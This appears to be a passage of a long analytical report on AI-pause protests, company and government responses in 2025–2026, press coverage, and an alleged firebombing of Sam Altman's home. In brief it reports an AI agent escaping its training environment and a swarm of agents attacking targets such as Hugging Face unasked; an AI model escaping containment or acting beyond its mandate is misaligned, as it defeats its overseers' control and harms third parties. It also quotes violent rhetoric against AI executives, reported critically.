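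### Silence during the fasts

Two weeks into Guido Reichstadter's fast, The SF Standard reported that Anthropic had not publicly responded. Particle News' *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause* reported that neither company immediately answered reporters' questions. Looking back five months later, Morgan found that the two companies had not responded.

Anthropic's silence is hard to interpret. It may have ignored Reichstadter because it thought he was a crank, because it had no good answer to his question about its right to risk his life, or because it feared that if Dario Amodei met one hunger striker, others would try the same thing.

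Amodei came closest to a reply in January 2026, when he complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that some of the "least sensible voices" had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them" when worries about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024. He named nobody and seems to have meant social media accounts rather than street protesters. But he did give a reason for rejecting a halt, and Reichstadter was not given one.

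### Police, prosecutors and a court order

OpenAI called the police in February 2025, which led to Wynd Kaufmyn's trial. A judge ordered Reichstadter to stay away from the company's premises, and police arrested him in December 2025 for allegedly violating that order. His own trial was due to begin the next day, but the court postponed it, according to Particle News' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*. Judge Maria E. Evangelista left the trial judge to decide whether Sam Altman had to testify.

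The Daily Beast's *Billionaire AI Overlord Sam Altman Ambushed Onstage* reports that when the investigator walked on stage with the subpoena, a security official took the papers and the audience jeered. Altman avoided touching them. The court later threw the subpoena out, so it never forced him to answer the protesters' questions.

OpenAI's call to the police is very weak evidence of how it regards its critics, because other businesses would also call them if somebody chained their doors shut. The district attorney made the decision to prosecute. Reichstadter told KQED that OpenAI's work is "not a legitimate business", but a trespassing case mostly concerns whether an owner may exclude people from a building.

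### Contact without negotiation

After WIRED reported the threat against OpenAI, PauseAI US said in a statement that it consults the authorities and any on-site security when it holds protests. Such conversations help determine where people may stand, but they do not require anyone with power over a company's research to discuss a pause.

Futurism reported that marchers in March 2026 wanted Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei to commit publicly to a pause, and then took similar demands to OpenAI and xAI. None of the three companies has made that commitment.

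### What Trazzi asked for

Trazzi worded his demand to Demis Hassabis in two ways. In his announcement, *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, he asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would "halt the development of frontier AI models" if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. In Business Insider's *I'm on hunger strike* (2025), he asked for a commitment "not to release another frontier model" on much the same condition.

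A company that only stopped releasing models could still train stronger ones and use them internally, including to speed up its own research. Protesters at Trazzi's later marches asked companies to promise publicly to halt development if every other major company agreed, so that is the demand to compare with what the executives have said.

| Date | Speaker | Position on a halt | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
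| January 2026 | Hassabis | Thinks he would advocate a pause | All the other big AI companies are willing |
| September 12, 2026 | Amodei | Slower progress, but no halt to training | Cooperation among companies in democratic countries |
| September 12, 2026 | Altman | Agrees with Amodei on pacing | No need to wait for a law |
| September 12, 2026 | Hassabis | Calls Amodei's direction correct | None stated |
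| November 30, 2026 | Amodei | Rejects a pause, but delays one training run | None for the delay |
| November 30, 2026 | Altman and Greg Brockman | Proof of safeguards before AI passes each threshold | Labs agree on shared limits |

### Hassabis on a conditional pause

Hassabis was sympathetic to part of Trazzi's argument before the fasts began. In a February 2025 interview with Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, he warned that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. He added that rules work only when most nations agree to them.

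At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he answered, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Chang's condition was almost identical to Trazzi's, and no other lab leader's answer has come closer to meeting the demand. But this was a hesitant answer about advocating a pause, not a promise that DeepMind would take part in one. Around the same time, he said in Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that "it may be a good thing" if progress was not as fast.

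By July he was proposing a different remedy, an American-led body to test frontier models. Under the plan, described in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the United States. The requirement would restrict releases, as Trazzi asked in his Business Insider essay, but developers could sell models that passed and keep training others.

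### Amodei on pacing

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. However, Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

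Amodei's plan goes further than Trazzi's demand in one respect. If "all the other major AI companies" includes Chinese ones, Trazzi's pause would not begin until they agreed. Amodei would have American companies slow down sooner, though by no more than their lead over China.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. That is hard to reconcile with the Anthropic Institute's earlier statement about pausing if rivals verifiably did the same. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Because this condition depends on Anthropic's own opinion, outsiders could not tell when the company had to keep its promise.

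On the same day, he announced that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). These steps are small, but Anthropic is taking them regardless of what its rivals do.

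### Altman, Brockman and the limits on superintelligence

Altman tweeted on September 12 that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he called the idea of embedded evaluators great and said OpenAI would follow suit. In a step resembling a pause, OpenAI also stopped training and testing its most capable models for a time that month, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where it was training. A lab can evidently halt on its own when it is worried enough, but OpenAI uses the episode to argue that cautious labs need shared rules to avoid falling behind.

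On November 30 Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed such rules. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. Their two principles, as quoted by Downes (2026) in *People must remain in control of the future*, are that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that progress beyond each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

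The second principle sounds much like PauseAI's demand that builders prove their systems are safe before going further. The main difference is that PauseAI would stop work now, whereas OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The proposal also calls for limits that can rise, rather than the "halt" in Trazzi's wording, and it applies to superintelligence rather than "frontier AI models", which may leave the next few models unaffected.

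The proposal would amount to a pause if labs set the first threshold at the level of today's models, because they would have to stop until they had proved their safeguards. If they set it far above that, nothing would change for years. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. They do suggest a measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text, and say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which is a fair description until labs adopt a strict threshold.

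### The antitrust suit

Six days after the September 12 statements, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs' evidence includes Amodei's essay and the replies from Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who wrote that "Dario is right".

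The subscribers and Trazzi interpret such statements in opposite ways. The suit depends on the existence of an agreement, while Trazzi complains that the companies have not committed to anything. On the wording alone, Trazzi has the better case, because none of the four men named a date, a rate of progress or a model that his company would not build.

The suit also exposes a legal problem with the conditional pause, which asks rivals to coordinate on producing less. Amodei had anticipated this and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, so their complaint would not apply to a government-ordered pause.

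### Whether protest caused the shift

Trazzi fasted a year before the executives called for a slowdown. The fast could have influenced them, since arguments can take that long to spread, but so could many other things that happened in between.

Amodei says that two things convinced him. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets, including Hugging Face, that nobody had asked them to attack. He does not list protest as a reason. This is only moderate evidence that protest did not sway him, because people do not always know why they changed their minds, and an executive who credited activists would encourage more protests. OpenAI's September pause, which followed an escape rather than a protest, supports the same conclusion.

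Pressure from employees is another plausible cause. In July, AI workers at several labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Vanderpool (2026) reports that the antitrust plaintiffs cite this statement as an early part of the alleged agreement. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic four days before Amodei's essay appeared. Coxon's warning may have affected when Amodei published, but Amodei had probably spent more than four days on a 3,800-word plan with a new company commitment. Some resignations concerned other matters. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* reports that Alex Turner left after failing to stop Google from letting the American military use its models for almost anything.

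Polls don't explain the timing well, because Americans were about as likely to say AI was moving too fast in February as in late September. But politicians had started to care more. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes legislators who realized, 51 days before the midterm elections, that they could win votes by cracking down on AI. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid restrictions designed by others, such as the pause that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted.

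Critics also suspect a commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed that everyone slow down. That could explain his essay but not why his rivals endorsed it, since a slowdown might leave them behind Anthropic. David Sacks suggested a motive they could all share, "regulatory capture", in which incumbents shape the rules to suit themselves. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic's six-week delay partly meets that challenge.

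Comparing the four companies also suggests that protest was not the main cause. OpenAI had faced blockades, a subpoena and years of demonstrations, while xAI had been one stop on the march in March. Yet Musk endorsed Amodei's essay an hour and a half before Altman did. If protest had been the main cause, OpenAI should have responded well before xAI. All four leaders were probably reacting to the same events, or to one another.

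Axios reported Hassabis's plan for a watchdog three days after Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco in July. He is very unlikely to have devised it in three days, so the timing alone doesn't show that the march prompted it.

The antitrust suit may produce better evidence. If it goes far enough, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' internal messages from before September 12, which might show whether executives were discussing hackers, employees, elections or marchers. Coxon and the employees who signed the July statement could say whether the protests influenced them. If so, protest might have worked indirectly. Chang could say where she got her question. The response to a large protest in a month without an alarming incident would also be useful evidence. The nearest example so far is Reichstadter's 30-day fast, after which Anthropic made no changes visible to outsiders.

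On current evidence, protest was at most a minor cause of the slowdown. If it contributed, it most likely did so by giving journalists and employees a precise demand to put to executives once the executives had other reasons to listen.

### Ministers, legislators and President Trump

The British government's response in September 2026 followed the same pattern. PauseAI UK was outside Downing Street the week Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, spoke at the annual congress of Britain's trade unions. According to Foot, Haigh urged ministers to "heed the warnings" from AI's leading developers. She spoke of "huge risks" without the right guardrails and said the government was ready to work with international partners. The protesters share these concerns, but Haigh credited them to the people building AI and did not endorse a pause.

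No legislator appears to have cited the marches or fasts as a reason for acting. The clearest case of legislators working with a protest group came shortly before the fasts. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter published by PauseAI. They accused DeepMind of releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without key safety information, breaking a promise it had made at an international summit. They asked DeepMind only to keep its existing commitments, so signing was a much smaller step than supporting a pause, but it shows that dozens of politicians were willing to associate publicly with PauseAI.

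In the United States, President Trump at first rejected the executives' calls for regulation and, according to Fortune, described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". He softened later in the autumn, telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). In between, Amodei writes, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, and the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Both steps fall far short of the treaty that Stop the AI Race asked Trump and the Chinese president for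 in November.

Florida's attorney general went further than the White House. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September he asked a court for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. He also wanted the court to keep minors off ChatGPT. His request is close to what PauseAI means by a pause, since it would stop development until OpenAI met a safety condition, but it applies to only one company.

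### What a company's reaction can show

A company's reaction is evidence that its legitimacy is in dispute only if a company that everybody trusted would have reacted differently. Silence and calls to the police are not evidence of this, because a trusted company would also ignore a stranger in its doorway and have a chain removed from its door. The calls for a slowdown are more informative, but they mostly show how dangerous executives think AI has become. A company may want to slow down for safety even if nobody disputes its legitimacy, just as an airline may ground its planes after a crash when nobody disputes its right to fly.

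The executives' statements about their own authority are better evidence. Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and in its November proposal OpenAI leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Both companies accept that their own judgment is not enough, which is much of what Reichstadter was trying to get Amodei to admit.

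Such remarks are easy to make, and both companies are still building more capable models. They could reply that society needs to decide only about superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. That position is reasonable if someone other than the developers decides where superintelligence begins, because whoever decides that also decides when the public gets its say.

Their call for a slowdown has brought new objections from people who do not appear to have taken part in the protests. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer in the antitrust suit, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. Both object to a few executives setting the pace of AI development by themselves, though neither is asking for Trazzi's pause. Their objections are more direct evidence that the companies' legitimacy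 is contested than anything the companies did in response to the protesters, because Karpf and Rowley dispute the companies' authority openly and give reasons that anyone can assess.

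## News coverage and the effect of violence

Reporters mostly quoted the protesters when they covered the hunger strikes of September 2025, but mostly quoted police and lawyers after the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. When warnings of extinction reached a mass audience that September, they came mainly from people who worked at AI companies.

### Four moments in the press

The SF Standard sent a reporter to sit with Guido Reichstadter during his fast, and its article listed his demands and quoted no critics. Business Insider went further and published an essay by Michaël Trazzi. But even friendly coverage was sometimes imprecise about what the men wanted. The Standard's headline had them "calling for an end to AI", whereas Morgan reports that Reichstadter used his chalkboard to tell Anthropic to stop the race to general intelligence. The article also implied that both men wanted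 a halt only if other companies paused too, which was Trazzi's position but not Reichstadter's.

News outlets covered the attack on Altman's home as a crime story. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) drew on the criminal complaint, and Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* quoted the judge and the lawyers. Reporters cover most court cases this way, and readers wouldn't expect them to explain PauseAI's treaty. Goldman, writing in Fortune, interviewed Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders. Elmore had flown to Washington for a peaceful demonstration but had to answer questions about a suspected attacker. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, also for Fortune, treated the attack as part of a much wider dislike of AI.

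Wynd Kaufmyn's case attracted little interest until she went to jail. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at Stop AI's press conference on the morning her trial began, and it wrote that the group had "struggled to gain traction" in San Francisco. In August, outlets as far away as Israel covered her week in jail. IBTimes UK's headline quoted her appeal to AI executives, "Regain Your Humanity", and Democracy Now! interviewed her from jail. Her argument had not changed since June, but news outlets were more interested in the jailing of a 69-year-old retired teacher than in a press conference.

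In September 2026, news outlets covered the claim that AI could kill everyone, but they focused mostly on AI researchers and executives rather than protesters. Zeteo presented nine of them who feared this outcome, and acknowledged that critics had "long been ringing" the same alarm bells. Jacob Coxon appeared on CNN. Reichstadter had said much the same as Coxon a year earlier, from a folding chair on the sidewalk. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) featured the executives in its headline. Foot's report on PauseAI UK's new sign-ups was an exception, because it quoted an organizer, Joseph Miller.

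### The protest paradigm

Media researchers use the term "protest paradigm" for a set of reporting habits that make protesters look marginal or dangerous. Joseph Chan and Chin-Chuan Lee introduced the idea in 1984 in a study of Hong Kong newspapers, and Douglas McLeod and James Hertog developed it in the 1990s. Reporters who follow the paradigm describe clashes and costumes instead of arguments, rely on officials as sources, and suggest that the public opposes the protesters. A reporter on deadline can do this without being hostile, because an arrest is quicker to describe than an argument about superintelligence, and the police will usually supply the details.

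Readers who saw only the headline of *Body Bags Found Outside OpenAI HQ* (Dellinger, 2026) could have mistaken a memorial for a death threat. The headline links the body bags to executives who "Increasingly Fear for Their Lives", but the article explains that the bags were not a threat. Two activist groups had laid them out to protest OpenAI's work for the Defense Department, beside a banner naming children killed when an American bomb hit an Iranian school.

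Labels can have a similar effect. Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* calls the man behind the alleged threat of November 2025 an "anti-AI diehard". Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* summarizes a Wall Street Journal story that described him as part of a larger movement of people who had left careers for think tanks, nonprofits and street protest.

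| Habit | Coverage that fits the paradigm | Coverage that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Describing conduct instead of the claim | Wilkins's headline has protesters "storming" OpenAI's lobbying office, where they held a two-hour occupation | Zeteo is mostly about whether AI could kill everyone |
| Relying on officials | OPB uses the criminal complaint | The SF Standard mostly quotes the hunger strikers |
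| Suggesting that the public is against the protesters | Gazetteer SF remarks on Stop AI's poor attendance | Nolan cites polls showing that many people dislike AI |
| Using labels that suggest danger | Futurism writes of a "diehard" | Morgan describes Reichstadter's "calm concern" |

The protest paradigm best describes coverage of protests where somebody broke the law or seemed about to. In a 2012 study of newspapers in several countries, Michael Boyle and colleagues similarly found that how critically the papers covered a group depended more on its tactics than on its goals.

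September 2026 looks like an exception, since reporters took seriously a claim they had often treated as a curiosity. But they still relied on people in authority. The political scientist Lance Bennett argued in 1990 that journalists tend to limit the views they report to those powerful people already express. Once researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI said that AI might kill everyone, reporters could cover the fear fully without quoting any protesters.

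These articles are only a small selection. To describe press coverage as a whole, a researcher would have to draw stories from a news database and have several people classify them independently.

### Why coverage is a poor measure of acceptance

News coverage depends on novelty, conflict and famous names, not on how many people object. One man accused of throwing a firebomb made national news, while Stop AI's press conference attracted only one outlet. Judging public feeling by the number of articles would make violent opponents of AI seem more common than peaceful ones.

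Coverage can also increase enormously while opinion hardly changes. Coxon's warning dominated the news in September 2026, but polls showed little change in the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast.

News stories can influence what people believe about public opinion. In an experiment published in 1999, McLeod and Benjamin Detenber showed people different versions of a television report about an anarchist protest. Those who saw a version more favorable to the status quo were more critical of the protesters and estimated that fewer members of the public supported them. People who rely on the news to learn what others think about AI may therefore learn only what a reporter implied, and if they then keep their own doubts private, others will have less reason to voice theirs.

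### Sam Kirchner and the OpenAI lockdown

In November 2025 Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, walked out of a planning meeting, apparently frustrated that the group was moving away from its single focus on extinction. Morgan reports that Kirchner later came back and asked for access to the group's money. Matthew Hall, the new leader, says that Kirchner then hit him several times in the head and told him, "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner apologized, but Stop AI expelled him, told the police that he might be a danger to AI developers, and warned the companies.

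On the morning of November 21, members found his West Oakland home unlocked and empty. He had left his phone and laptop behind, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices and told employees to remove their badges when leaving and not to wear the company's logo. A senior member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of an active threat.

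It is unclear what Kirchner threatened to do, if anything. Callers told the police that he had talked of going to OpenAI's offices to "murder people". Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, and City Journal noted that a man reported for making threats near one of the offices may not have been Kirchner.

Some accounts went further than the evidence. Stop AI's statement said that Hall feared Kirchner might obtain a weapon, but City Journal reported that Kirchner had wanted the group's money to buy one. Friends were afraid for his safety and nobody knew whether he was hiding, but Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run* said he was hiding from the police. A judge did issue a warrant for his arrest, because he had missed a court hearing about the blockades. He was still missing in April 2026, and no court appears to have heard the allegations of assault and threats.

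### The attack on Altman's home

Prosecutors say that early on April 10, 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It started a small fire on top of a gate and injured nobody. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair, and told security guards that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

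*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) says that police found the suspect with kerosene, a lighter and a document called "Your Last Warning". The document advocated killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. Two days after the attack, police arrested two more people over a gunshot near Altman's property, but Nolan says it was unclear whether Altman was the target.

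Moreno-Gama is charged in federal court with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm. He also faces state charges, including two counts of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5, and a judge later refused to release him before trial. His lawyer told Fox News and other reporters that the case was "a property crime, at best", and has since said that Moreno-Gama was suffering from acute psychosis.

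In June the police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the accused man's hotel to request a late checkout, because they thought she might have helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). At a hearing on July 8, the court heard that his diagnosis could make him eligible for diversion, which generally means treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. His lawyers were not seeking it at that point (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19.

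Both protest groups condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over two years. PauseAI says none explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He also joined Stop AI's online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped posting when somebody told him it would.

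### Whether talk of extinction leads to violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who blames a small, well-funded community for the fear of extinction, thinks such violence is predictable. She told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalize young, anxious people even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone. In Techdirt, she cites statements by Stop AI's founders. Kirchner argued on a podcast in 2024 that a criminal record doesn't matter if everyone will soon be dead. That September, Reichstadter wrote that if people took precautions against AI developers proportional to the danger, many of the developers "would have a bullet put through their head".

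Such beliefs could lead to violence, since most people would allow force against someone about to kill their family. But they do not justify it, because killing one executive would not stop a company, let alone its rivals. John Sherman, the podcast's host, told Kirchner publicly that violence "would fail miserably" and have terrible consequences for the movement. Most activists accept this, but a desperate person may not consider it.

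Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, worries about peaceful campaigners being treated as a security threat. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) describes extremists who regard all technology as one machine and want to eradicate it. They have attacked power cables in Berlin and allegedly sabotaged electrical facilities in France. Lubrano wants governments and companies to engage with groups that call for regulation, because ignoring or repressing them may push more people toward extremism.

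Lubrano and Weiss-Blatt disagree less than they first appear to. Lubrano classifies movements, while Weiss-Blatt describes how a movement's language may affect individuals. PauseAI can be entirely peaceful and someone who hears its message can still turn violent. Lubrano's distinction also works better for groups than for individuals like Kirchner, who had a campaigner's aim but, if Hall is right, had given up a campaigner's methods.

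The evidence that talk of extinction causes violence is still weak. Friends said that Kirchner was consumed by the fear that AI might harm his sister, which supports Weiss-Blatt's argument. But Moreno-Gama was already seeing a psychiatrist, and nobody can know whether he would otherwise have found a different cause. More than 2,000 people had joined PauseAI's Discord server, and he appears to be the only one accused of such an attack, though Weiss-Blatt could reply that one attacker is enough.

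A better test would compare the number of attacks before and after September 2026, when the same warning reached many millions of people. But Lubrano points out that nobody has compiled a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks.

If alarming forecasts do radicalize people, protesters share the responsibility with others who make them, including some in the AI industry. According to RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), Moreno-Gama's document quoted an essay by Dario Amodei and cited his estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* argues that anyone who uses such language should also develop AI carefully, but that competition prevents the industry from doing so. A warning that leads to violence may still be true.

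Protest groups may also prevent some violence. Stop AI reported its founder to the police. Sizemore says the group's nonviolent organizing gives people "something other than violence to do". That is plausible, but it did not work for Moreno-Gama, who left the forum when he learned its rules.

### Experiments on extreme tactics

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the influence of a movement's more extreme members on support for its moderates. The effect can help the moderates if the extremists make them look reasonable, or harm them if the public blames the whole movement.

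In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate one. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, always described the same way, and a second group whose tactics or aims varied. People supported the moderates more when the second group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence. Radical aims did not have this effect. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, so participants identified with them more.

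In 2020 Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six experiments on how extreme tactics affect the movement that uses them. Participants learned about protesters who used either moderate tactics or more extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalizing property. Extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments. In five, they also reduced support for its cause, mostly regardless of participants' earlier views on the issue.

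The two sets of results are compatible because they concern support for different groups. A blockade by Stop AI might make Stop AI less popular and PauseAI more popular. It could also reduce support for a pause, even as PauseAI gains admirers.

Participants in these experiments gave ratings soon after reading a short description, so the results are hard to convert into a share of the public. A study of real protests gives some idea of the size of the effect. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 British people before and after the radical climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's ring road in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, with the largest rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study had no control group, so the researchers could not rule out other causes.

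Violence on a larger scale seems to do more harm. Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s. He estimated that violent protests after the murder of Martin Luther King Jr. shifted between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters toward the Republicans in 1968, whereas nonviolent protests had helped the Democrats. Newspapers contributed to the difference, because their headlines tended to focus on civil rights after nonviolent protests and on riots after violent ones. The violent protests were mass disturbances in many cities, so one firebomb at a gate would probably have a much smaller effect.

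Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on AI protests. Social Change Lab's trial in March 2026 tested messages about AI's harms, not forms of protest. An experiment could tell some people only about PauseAI, others also about Stop AI's blockades, and others about the firebombing, then ask everyone for their opinions of PauseAI and of a pause. The moderates might benefit less than in the earlier experiments, which kept the moderate and radical groups clearly separate. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and Moreno-Gama had posted on both groups' forums.

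### Whether violence says anything about public acceptance

Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote that he had to "set an example and demonstrate my sincerity in my message". By that reasoning, an attack shows sincerity through what the attacker is willing to suffer, as a fast or a jail term does. He was risking more than Reichstadter or Kaufmyn. But the risk is evidence of sincerity only if the person understands and accepts it, which is doubtful if he was psychotic. Even a sincere attack, like a hunger strike, would show only what one person believed and almost nothing about how many others object.

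Some people online approved of the firebombing. Lubrano quotes a comment that the attack "should be a nightly occurrence". But people who comment on a firebombing are not typical of the public, and some may have been joking.

Nolan cites better evidence of discontent. An NBC News poll in March found that 26 percent of American voters had a positive view of AI and 46 percent a negative one. A Gallup poll found that the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI had risen from 22 to 31 percent in a year. Both polls came out before Moreno-Gama's attack, so the discontent they measured was not a reaction to it.

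Condemnation of the attack is not evidence that people accept frontier AI either. Stop AI condemned it and still wants a permanent ban.

Kirchner seems to have thought the public was on his side. WIRED quoted an earlier press release in which he said that stopping AGI development altogether was "not radical amongst the general public". If he was right, he had good reason to keep campaigning peacefully, because a group that most people agree with can hope to win a vote. Someone who turns to violence has more likely given up on persuading the public, or believes there is no time left to do it.
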